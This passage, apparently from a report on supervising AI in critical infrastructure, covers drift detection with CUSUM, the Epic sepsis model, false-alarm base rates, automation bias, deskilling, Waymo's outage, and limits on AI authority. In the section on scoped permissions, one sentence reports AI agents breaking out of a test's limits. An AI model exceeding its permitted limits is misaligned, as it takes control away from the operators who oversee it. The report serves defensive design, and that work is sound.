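A model that is slightly wrong every hour may never break a physical limit, so detecting the error requires statistics. *An Overview of the Prospects and Challenges of Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review about energy management in small grids, distinguishes data drift, where the inputs change, from concept drift, where the relation between the inputs and the right answer changes. A worn sensor or a new season can cause data drift. Engineers can measure data drift from the inputs alone, but they generally find concept drift by watching the model's errors.

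The classic tool is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Bourazas explains in lecture slides that ordinary control charts judge each observation on its own and so throw away recent history, while CUSUM keeps a running total of the deviations:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − m − k), with an alarm when S(t) exceeds h.

For a load forecast, x(t) is the error in hour t (actual demand minus forecast), and m is the average error when the model is healthy. Subtracting the allowance k every hour pulls the total back towards zero when the errors are only ordinary noise. The threshold h is how large the total must get to raise an alarm. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, advises setting k to half the shift one wants to detect quickly.

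Take invented figures in which the healthy error averages zero with a standard deviation of 100 megawatts. To catch a shift of one standard deviation, k is 50 and h is five standard deviations, or 500. Now a large data centre connects and the forecast becomes about 100 megawatts too low:

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (MW) | 120 | 60 | 180 | 90 | 20 | 150 | 110 | 70 | 130 | 100 |
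| S (MW) | 70 | 80 | 210 | 250 | 220 | 320 | 380 | 400 | 480 | 530 |

The alarm comes in the tenth hour, although no single error reached even two standard deviations. On average S grows by 100 − 50 = 50 an hour, so it needs about ten hours to reach 500. A rule that waits for one error above 300 megawatts would take 44 hours on average. Tables from the statistics company SAS give CUSUM's average delay as 10.4 hours, falling to 4 for a shift twice as large and rising to 38 for one half as large. They also show the price of a faster alarm:

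| Threshold h, in standard deviations | Average time between false alarms | Average delay for a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335 hours (14 days) | 8.4 hours |
| 5 | 931 hours (39 days) | 10.4 hours |
| 6 | 2,553 hours (106 days) | 12.4 hours |

Each step up in the threshold adds two hours of delay and nearly triples the time between false alarms. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), which concerns telecom networks, cites the general result that the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows in proportion to it. The figures above cover only errors that are too high. Watching for errors in both directions halves the time between false alarms.

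This trade-off is unusually good, but it assumes that hourly errors are independent. Forecast errors tend to come in runs, because an unexpectedly hot afternoon throws off several hours of forecasts in a row, so false alarms will be more frequent in practice. *Outage Identification from Electricity Market Data* (2026) recommends calibrating the threshold on past events. It used CUSUM to infer transmission line outages from electricity demand and prices, which might give a coordinator in MISO's position another independent check. In 1,000 simulated runs, the median delay was between 1.3 and 7.7 hours, depending on how rare false alarms had to be. Even 1.3 hours would have been slow for the August 2003 blackout. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) applies the same formula to grid measurements to detect when AI data centres' demand moves together.

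Results on general machine-learning tasks are much less encouraging. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), CUSUM's average precision (the share of alarms that were real) and recall (the share of drifts it caught) were below 0.3 for the artificial drifts in the test, and most other detectors did little better. One detector did well when the experimenters shuffled the input features but scored zero when they changed the classes, as would be expected if it monitored only the inputs.

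Small batches of data can also cause false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with five common detectors on a public dataset about incomes. One popular measure gave frequent false alarms when a batch had fewer than about 200 records, and a model that makes one forecast an hour needs more than eight days to produce 200. False alarms also become more likely as the number of tests grows. If a utility watches 50 unrelated inputs and each gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of days, there will be at least one false alarm on 39 per cent of days. In the simulation, making every test stricter reduced false alarms but often made the detectors miss real drift.

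Drift tests are designed to detect stale models, but they can also catch a bad update if errors rise after it. They miss a model that was wrong from the start, because its usual errors become the baseline. They also miss an attacker who falsifies the measured demand to match a false forecast, because this hides the forecast error.

### The sepsis model that COVID-19 made stale

Hospitals saw a sudden case of drift in 2020. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the health-records company Epic, scores each patient from 0 to 100 for risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment saves lives. The University of Michigan's hospital alerted staff when the score reached 6. According to the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, nurses reported early in the pandemic that alerts had risen to a level that felt untenable. The hospital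 switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), who included the chair of the committee that took the decision, explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the pandemic had fundamentally changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The model had learned to treat fever as a sign of sepsis, but many patients on the wards now had fevers caused by a virus. The nurses detected this change, which is an example of concept drift as defined above.

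*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that daily alerts rose by 43 per cent, from 953 to 1,363, between the third week before the hospitals' first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, while the number of inpatients fell by 35 per cent. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent. The study did not measure whether the alerts were right, and some of the extra ones may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. The findings therefore show a heavier burden on staff, but only suggest that the model had become less accurate.

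Software could probably have flagged the change sooner. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with alerts averaged 9.0 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. In the second week after it, the share was 10.6 per cent, already beyond a simple limit of three standard deviations. An alarm then would have come one or two weeks before Michigan switched off the alerts. CUSUM raises an alarm a week later than the simple limit on the same weekly figures, because it works best on small, lasting shifts and this one was large. These figures are pooled from 24 hospitals, so Michigan's own might have differed.

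The sepsis model had an older problem that no drift test would have found. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that in an external validation at a large academic hospital, the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and gave alerts on 18 per cent of all hospitalisations.

A model can also go stale too slowly for anyone on a ward to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model that was trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and was about seven years out of date. Per 100 patients, it missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and gave seven more false alarms among the 89 without it.

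### When the right answer comes late or never

A load forecast can be checked against actual demand within the hour, but a sepsis prediction takes longer to check. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, counted a patient as septic only when the records showed a body fluid culture, at least two doses of antibiotics and signs of organ dysfunction within set periods. A monitor that uses this definition cannot score a prediction until that evidence is available. Sometimes it is never possible to tell whether an alert was right, because the alert may lead a doctor to give antibiotics early enough to prevent sepsis, which makes a successful alert look like a false one.

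Predictive maintenance has the same difficulty. CISA's example is a model that should warn of generator failure 30 days ahead. If nobody acts on a warning, it can take up to 30 days to learn whether it was right, and once a crew replaces the part, nobody can observe whether it would have failed. The crew could inspect each part they remove and record whether it was worn. This would help show whether the warnings were right, but it would not catch parts the model wrongly passed as sound.

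Until operators know the actual outcomes, they have to monitor substitutes for accuracy, such as the model's inputs, its outputs or the number of alerts. CISA suggests looking for outliers in the predicted downtime of equipment. A model can become less accurate without any change in these measures, and a change does not always mean that accuracy has fallen. For example, a hospital may be admitting sicker patients.

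Knowing when something upstream has changed also helps, and it requires no statistics. Finlayson and colleagues give hospitals a checklist of 14 kinds of change to watch for, with examples such as new scanners, a new system of diagnostic codes and routine updates to the records software that quietly redefine a variable. They want IT staff to flag such changes to the people responsible for the models, and clinicians to have an easy way to report predictions that look wrong. A utility could likewise alert the people responsible for its models whenever it replaces a sensor or connects a data centre.

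### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of every 10,000 hourly windows, and a detector catches 95 per cent of faults and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of normal windows. In a million windows there are 100 faults, and the detector catches 95. The other 999,900 windows produce 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.0094, or about 1 in 106.

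The detector is good by most standards, but faults are so rare that false alarms from a small percentage of normal hours far outnumber them. CISA therefore advises operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives. It also advises them to understand the conditions in which the AI is likely to fail.

This may be tolerable for one model, which would have one fault in about 14 months and a false alarm every four days. If each alarm takes half an hour to investigate, finding one fault takes about 53 hours of work, which is worthwhile if the fault could black out a town. With 50 such models, however, the control room would have 12 false alarms a day, which would take six hours to investigate. People who have found dozens of alarms false in a row will reasonably expect the next one to be false too, and may stop investigating.

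Something like this seems to have happened with the sepsis model. Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of its alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, which attributes this to workload as well as the model's failings. Epic's newer version is better, but most of its alerts are still false. In their 2026 study of 227,091 hospital visits, Wong and colleagues set the threshold to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, and found that 13 to 26 per cent of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

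Reducing false alarms helps more than catching a few more faults. If the false-alarm rate in the example falls to 0.1 per cent, about 1 alarm in 12 is real. Requiring two detectors to agree helps even more. If each has the original error rates and their errors are independent, the pair catches 90 per cent of faults and nearly half of its alarms are real. But two detectors that read the same sensor will often be wrong together, so a drift test on a forecast needs to be paired with a detector that uses separate data. An alarm from only one detector can go on an engineer's daily list, so that the control-room siren sounds only when both agree.

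### Checking for tampering

Integrity checks look for changes to the AI or its data, whether or not its answers have changed. An operator can compute a cryptographic hash of a model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with a stored hash each time the model starts. The stored hash should be kept where an attacker with access to the model cannot reach it. CISA's advice to keep a known good state applies here, since the hash shows whether the running model is still the approved one.

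Documents an assistant retrieves are harder to check for tampering, because they are supposed to change. A digital signature can show that the planning engineer wrote a topology note and that nobody has edited it since. Sensor readings could carry signatures too, but much old equipment cannot add them.

Hash and signature checks catch tampering that happens after the operator records the hash or the author signs the document. They miss earlier poisoning of the model, and they don't detect wrong or stale content. The assistant's stale topology note would pass, because nobody had changed it since its author wrote it. If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, the operator cannot hash it, but can ask it the same hundred questions every night and look for changed answers. This would reveal many unannounced updates, though a poisoned model could still pass, as it can in validation.

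The remaining defence is to look for manipulation in the process itself. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, designed disturbances that an attacker might cause and tested detectors against them on a simulated plant and on data from a real one, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In the simulator, at the second of four severity levels, the conventional detectors caught every instance of six of the seven disturbances, and the neural networks caught at least 89 per cent of instances for two. Detection rates fell unevenly on the real plant's data, where the neural networks had the lowest rates. Detectors that ranked higher in the simulator also tended to rank higher on the real data, so a simulator may help an operator choose a detector, but the operator cannot use it to predict how many attacks that detector will catch.

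Detectors also become stale. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) found that even the standard datasets for testing attack detection in industrial control systems change enough over time to make a fixed detector ineffective. It recommends tracking the false-alarm rate as an early sign of drift and recalibrating often. *Real-Time Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Industrial IoT Environments* (2026) automates this for a smart factory, where a software update or a replaced robot can make normal operation look abnormal. When the anomaly rate rises consistently, the system raises a drift alarm, collects new data and adjusts the detector.

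Retraining a detector on new data when anomalies rise steadily is convenient if the plant has changed, but an attack in progress can also cause such a rise, and the detector would then learn to treat the attack as normal. In critical infrastructure, a person should find out why the anomalies are rising before the detector learns from the new data. The record of recent plant changes is a sensible place to start.

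## How well people supervise AI in operation

A detector only helps if someone acts on its alarm, and bad advice that sets off no alarm goes straight to the operator. To stop bad advice, the operator has to notice that something needs attention, understand what the AI and the plant are doing, judge whether the advice is right, decide what to do instead and act before the harm occurs. AEP's phone call in 2003 alerted FirstEnergy's operator to the problem, but he misjudged it. An operator in the grid control room could work out that the topology note is stale and still be unable to act, if only a manager can suspend the assistant.

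### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why supervising automation is harder than it looks. She wrote about process plants and aircraft, but most of her argument applies to AI with little change. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can. Operators are left with the tasks nobody knew how to automate, which are mostly the abnormal ones, and lose the routine work that used to give them practice.

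Physical skills decay without use, so an operator who has spent years watching an automatic system may perform like a beginner when taking over. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than normal.

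The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The hydrogen crew that has stopped looking at its gauges would have less than 200 seconds to form the same picture.

Simply watching is no easier, because experiments going back to 1950 showed that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Making them write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Monitoring therefore has to rely on automatic alarms, and Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarm system failed. Twenty years later, FirstEnergy's alarm system failed and nobody noticed.

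Bainbridge argued that if a company installs a computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, an operator cannot check its decisions as they are made and can only judge whether they look acceptable. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

### Following wrong advice

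Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to overlook events the automation fails to report, despite contrary evidence. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the classic experiment. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

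The flights contained 100 events. The aid failed to flag six of them and gave a wrong prompt on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unflagged events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one of them followed no wrong prompts.

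Skitka's averages also make it possible to work out the overall effect of the aid:

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved the total score, but it gained 11 correct responses on the easy events and lost 6 on the other 12. A manager who looked only at the average when deciding whether to buy it would miss those losses. If a mistake on one of those 12 events does more than about twice as much harm as a mistake elsewhere, the students were better off without the aid. In a control room, the most harmful mistakes may well be concentrated in the unusual situations where the AI is most likely to be wrong.

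These were students doing a simple task for course credit, but professionals have made similar mistakes. According to Aviation Today (2000), nearly all the pilots in a related simulator study shut down an engine after a false fire message. They had five other indicators of an engine fire, and in a questionnaire afterwards they said the message alone was not enough reason to shut an engine down.

More recent evidence comes mainly from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which wrong AI suggestions cut the share of mammograms that 27 radiologists read correctly from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 46 per cent, depending on the radiologists' experience. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice helped a great deal but wrong advice made people less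 accurate than with no advice.

It is hard to say how far such results apply to daily work, because experimenters have to make the AI wrong fairly often. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on emergency medicine, 3 of the 12 recommendations each participant saw were wrong. The researchers wanted enough errors to measure over-reliance without making participants stop trusting the system. An assistant in a control room would hopefully be wrong much less often, and its users would probably be less alert to its errors. On the other hand, real operators know their plant and can phone a colleague.

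Evidence from control rooms is limited. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) compared levels of support in a simulated formaldehyde plant, with AI decision support as the most advanced. Each of the four groups had 23 people, but most were master's students and their average age was 25, so the study provides little evidence about experienced crews. Experienced users of AI are still scarce in some sectors. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes the use of AI decision support in transmission operators' control rooms as "still in its infancy".

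### Losing the skill to work without AI

The best-known study of skill loss with modern AI comes from four Polish endoscopy centres that began using AI to spot polyps in late 2021. The AI was on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in roughly the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

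Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, when working without the AI, they found one in 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The fall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it.

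However, the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, the centres took more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies almost doubled. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before they had any AI. Their skill may have fallen, with the AI making up only half of the loss, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The study cannot fully separate these two explanations.

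Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss of skill. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7 per cent of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, 31.5 per cent with it and 30.0 per cent after its removal. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once the AI has gone. Their own result is not conclusive either, because the confidence interval for the six experienced doctors allows a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

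If the loss is real but temporary, it is still a problem for infrastructure, because operators would perform worst on their first day without the AI, when the service depends on them most.

### Unclear authority and too much to do

*When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. Some crews could not tell which automatic system was in charge of which function. They sometimes could not see changes in the set-up, and control could return to them late and abruptly. Large numbers of alerts obscured the cues they needed, and misbehaving automation could speed events up. The cases show that a crew can lose track of who is in control even when the written rules are clear, but they include only flights on which something went wrong, so they cannot show how often automation prevented trouble.

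Automation can also make the remaining work more tiring. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, described a call centre that automated its easy calls. Stress rose because the staff had difficult calls all day, with no easy ones in between. A control room that hands its routine switching to an AI could have the same problem.

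### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a request for confirmation that it is safe to go. According to Fortune (2025), some cars stopped with their hazard lights blinking and did not cross, and others stopped in the middle of the junction.

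According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a concentrated spike in confirmation requests. The requests backed up, and slow responses in some cases added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and told the cars to pull over. Waymo says it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

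Waymo did not say how many requests came in or how many people were answering them, so the following figures are invented. Suppose four people answer requests and each answer takes 45 seconds. Each person can handle 80 requests an hour, so the team can handle 320. On an ordinary day it receives 20 an hour. During the power cut, the cars reach 1,000 dark signals an hour and ask for help at 40 per cent of them, which makes 400 requests an hour. The backlog grows by 80 an hour. After two hours, 160 cars are waiting, and a new request waits 160 / 320 of an hour, or 30 minutes.

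| Requests per hour | Share of staff time needed | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6% | Almost none |
| 200 | 63% | 10 seconds |
| 300 | 94% | 2.6 minutes |
| 400 | 125% | Keeps growing, 30 minutes after two hours |

The middle rows use the standard queueing formula for requests that arrive at random. Because such requests come in bunches, delays become serious before the staff run out of capacity. A fifth person would raise the capacity to exactly 400 an hour, and the queue would still grow long. If the cars asked half as often, the wait would fall to about 10 seconds. Real queues in a power cut are probably worse than the formula suggests, since a stalled car blocks others, which may then need help too.

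This team could handle 16 times its normal workload, but it still failed because one event made every car request help at once. The same could happen at a utility where one operator approves the actions of fifty AI tools. She would cope easily on most days, but a storm could bring requests from all fifty within minutes, along with many alarms, most of them false.

Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". That should shorten the queue, but it removes some of the human checks, so safety depends on the cars' own judgement at dark junctions. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that regulators should require some proof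 that the cars would cope with an earthquake. That seems reasonable, because an earthquake could reduce the number of staff and cut their connection to the cars while multiplying the requests.

### Approving, vetoing and reviewing

People can supervise an AI by approving each action, by watching it and stepping in, or by reviewing its actions afterwards. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) call the first two control, since they can prevent a failure. They call review oversight, which finds and corrects failures or discourages future ones. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) match forms of supervision to tasks in critical infrastructure.

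Approval, often called "human in the loop", means that the AI cannot proceed until a person agrees. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend it for decisions with serious consequences, such as restoring service after an outage. It works if there are few decisions, waiting is safe and the approver has information that did not come from the AI. Waiting was unsafe for a Waymo car at a dark junction, because a car stopped in the middle of a junction is a hazard. An approver who sees only the AI's summary can check little more than whether it sounds plausible.

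With a veto, or "human on the loop", the AI acts by itself and a person can interrupt it. Sharma and Pursiainen suggest this for predictive maintenance and steady operation. The supervisor must be able to notice, understand, decide and act before harm occurs. Since nobody can watch a quiet screen for a whole shift, the supervisor will usually depend on an alarm to notice a problem. A veto therefore adds little protection against errors that don't trigger an alarm.

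Reviewing an AI's actions afterwards suits those that are fast, small and easy to reverse, such as minor voltage adjustments. It cannot prevent the first mistake, but it can prevent later ones. If 1 per cent of the AI's actions are wrong, a reviewer who recognises every mistake she sees has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 100 actions (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and a 95 per cent chance in a sample of 300. Rarer errors require much larger samples, so it makes sense to look first at actions that followed unusual inputs.

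Some actions, such as balancing loads within milliseconds, are too fast for a person to approve or veto. For these, Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation within predefined safety limits. They also describe "human in command", in which people set the goals and limits but leave individual actions to the AI. An organisation can use several of these arrangements at once and switch between them, but each switch could cause the confusion about authority that Rayo and colleagues found in cockpits.

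### Does a human in the loop add safety?

Critics think the human overseer is often there mainly to take the blame. Manheim and Homewood argue that a person who only approves a computer's decisions gives the process a "veneer of human oversight". They cite a warning that the human in the loop can become an "empty procedural shell". At the National Academies workshop, Missy Cummings of George Mason University described people who could oversee driverless cars but could not intervene to prevent a crash. If an investigation blames the overseer, the managers who designed the impossible job may never have to change it.

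Mosier, Skitka and Heers ran a simulator study with airline pilots that came close to testing whether blame makes people more careful. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. Some pilots also "remembered" cues that had not been there, which is a reason not to rely on an operator's honest statement that she checked.

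There is also good evidence for human supervision. Woods lists crews' ability to reconfigure misbehaving automation as central to recovery in the aviation cases. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that people are better than AI at making sense of unprecedented situations, although stress and too much information impair their judgement. David Bates of Harvard University told the workshop that people working with AI can achieve more than fully autonomous systems.

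Much of this dispute is about the share of the AI's mistakes that its supervisors let through, which an organisation can measure. In the hydrogen example, an independent crew cut the missed build-ups from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Skitka's students let through about 65 per cent of the wrong prompts. If a crew did as badly, it and the AI together would miss about 1 in 150. The crew would still prevent about a third of the failures, which is worth having, but the figure in the safety documents might be 90 per cent.

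The same arithmetic helps with Bates's worry that people will oversee AI less closely as it becomes more accurate. Suppose the vendor cuts the AI's misses tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, and the crew stops checking altogether. Together they then miss 1 in 1,000, still much better than the earlier 1 in 150. At worst, a careless crew catches none of the AI's misses, so a large improvement in the model usually helps on balance, unless the crew was catching nearly all of them before.

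A company that wants to claim a safety benefit from human supervision should plant wrong AI advice in simulator sessions and count how often the crew rejects it. A company could formally meet its legal duties to provide human oversight without ever measuring this.

### What helps

To counter skill loss, Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or, failing that, training them on a simulator. The Polish study casts some doubt on whether this sensible advice is enough. After the AI arrived, nearly half of the colonoscopies were still done without it, which is far more manual practice than most control rooms could offer, and detection fell anyway. If the fall was a loss of skill, practice on alternate days did not prevent it. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established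 solution against deskilling right now". Simulator practice also lets trainers include faults that are too rare or too dangerous to try on the real plant.

Staffing needs to match demand in the worst hour. Waymo's case suggests reducing the number of requests before adding people. Extra people also help less than expected in catching errors. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka found that pairs made as many errors as people working alone. The second person may have relaxed because someone else was also responsible. A colleague with a separate source of information might do better than one who watches the same screen.

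Operators need independent indicators, but having them is not enough. Skitka's students still made mistakes even though they knew their gauges were perfectly accurate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, so comparing that output with the indicators should take as little effort as possible. Ideally, software should do the comparison, as in the control-room rule on live breaker positions. Bainbridge also thought that the most important readings should have displays wired directly to the plant, because the computer displays operators are used to may be unavailable in an emergency.

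Changes to the interface have had mixed results. In Skitka's second experiment, adding the word "Verify" to every prompt made no difference, and neither did telling students that they must verify each one. Teaching them about automation bias cut the number of wrong prompts they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not help them notice events that the aid had missed. Such teaching is easy to give and has a worthwhile effect on one kind of error, at least in students soon after the lesson.

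*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that AI explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Woods likewise reports a study in which AI explanations did not improve the joint performance of people and AI. The control-room case suggests why. The assistant could explain its advice to open line A by quoting the stale note, which would make the advice more convincing. An explanation that also showed the note's age and the live state of line C would be more useful, because the operator would have something to check. The format of an explanation may greatly change its effect, and *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* points out that earlier research on language models in medicine had mostly neglected how their explanations influence doctors.

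Another option is for the AI to offer several plans. GridOptions, one of the first AI tools in a transmission operator's control room, gives staff a set of plans for relieving an overloaded line. Having to compare plans may keep people thinking about the problem, though all the plans could be based on the same wrong data.

None of these measures helps when a failure develops within seconds. Bainbridge thought a process that can fail this fast needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

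## Limiting what the AI can do

Human supervision cannot stop a failure that develops within seconds, or one that nobody notices. An organisation can prepare for both by deciding in advance what the AI can do and building the system so that it can do nothing else. Thapa and colleagues call this bounded deployment, which they define as deliberately restricting an AI system's authority, its connections and how far the harm from its mistakes can spread. These limits work the same way whether the AI is wrong, stale or compromised.

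### Four levels of authority

An AI's level of authority is what it can technically do even if nobody is watching, whereas approval, veto and review describe what people do while it works.

| Level | What the AI can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only advice | Reads data and makes recommendations, with no means of sending a command | A planning aid such as GridOptions |
| Approved actions | Prepares a command that takes effect only after a person agrees | An assistant that drafts the switching sequence for restoring power after a storm |
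| Bounded automatic control | Acts by itself, within limits that other equipment enforces | Google's control of data-centre cooling |
| Open-ended control | Chooses its own actions and tools, with no fixed list of either | An agent with an engineer's account on the control network |

How much authority an AI should have in a particular use depends partly on whether staff can reverse its actions and how much harm it could cause. Staff can undo a voltage adjustment within seconds, but nobody can recall overdosed water that has reached people's taps. The size of the possible harm depends on the AI's permissions, not on what its designers expect it to do. If a utility expects its AI to open one breaker at a time but gives it access to every breaker in a substation, the harm to consider is the loss of the substation.

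It is safer to give an AI more freedom if a simple fallback controller can take over at any moment than if withdrawing the AI would stop the service. Very fast tasks favour automatic control because they leave no time for human approval, but an AI acting at that speed can also do damage quickly.

It seems best to let the least favourable criterion set the level. Chlorine dosing changes slowly and an ordinary controller is a good fallback, but an overdose is irreversible and could harm a whole town. An AI should therefore only advise on the dose, or adjust it within a narrow range. If a task is too fast for people and unsuitable for an AI on the other criteria, conventional automation should do it. CISA advises operators to check whether an established technology meets their needs before turning to AI.

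CISA and its partner agencies also advise operators to limit AI's active control of operational technology (OT) when no person is in the loop, since problems can escalate before anyone notices. They say large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, mainly because these models can invent plausible but false answers. They also note that developers usually build some randomness into the models, so the same question can get different answers, which is undesirable in a safety system.

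This advice is voluntary and dates from December 2025. Models have improved since then, which weakens the argument about invented answers, though even a better model could repeat the error in a stale topology note. The advice is also unclear about recommendations. An assistant that recommends opening line A is not formally making a safety decision, but it is making one in practice if operators follow most of its recommendations, as Skitka's students did even when the recommendations were wrong.

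### Enforcing the limits

The simplest way to keep an AI at the advisory level is to let data flow in only one direction. CISA prefers designs in which the OT network pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no standing access back in. Where the data goes on to business networks, CISA recommends one-way transfers through a holding area that staff can audit. Some operators use a data diode, which is hardware that can carry signals in only one direction. An attacker who takes over the AI then cannot reach the pumps through that link, but can still send bad advice to the operator who controls them.

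An AI that controls equipment needs a return path, which should be as narrow as possible. A cooling controller, for example, might accept one number every five minutes, the target temperature of the chilled water, and discard everything else.

Scoped permissions give the AI's account only the rights it needs for its task. The grid assistant could read topology notes and live breaker positions and draft a switching order, but it could not issue the order, edit the notes or switch off the software that compares the notes with the breaker positions. Thapa and colleagues also recommend putting an intermediary between the AI and its tools, isolating the AI from other systems and keeping a way to reverse its changes. Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026) reports that AI agents exceeded the limits of a test in July 2026, so operators should not rely on instructions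 alone to keep an agent within its permissions.

Range and rate limits restrict the commands themselves. Suppose the cooling controller accepts only targets between 6 and 10 °C and lets the AI change the target by at most half a degree every five minutes. Moving from one end of the range to the other then takes 40 minutes, which leaves time for an alarm to sound and a person to respond. Such limits are inexpensive and easy to test, but they treat each setting separately. Two settings can each be within range and still cause harm together, as can several AI controllers that affect one another. A rate limit also slows down a correct response to an emergency, so the controller that takes over from the AI should be exempt from it.

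### Runtime assurance

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. An automatic system detected the coming crash, levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce runtime assurance, in which a simple, verified mechanism overrides a complex controller before it can break a safety limit. Here the complex controller was the pilot, but it could equally be an AI.

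One common design, called the Simplex architecture, works in a loop:

1. The complex controller, here the AI, reads the state of the plant and proposes an action.
2. A monitor checks whether a trusted controller could still keep the plant safe if this action went ahead until the next check.
3. If it could, the action goes through unchanged. If not, the monitor hands control to the trusted controller, which is simple enough for engineers to verify.
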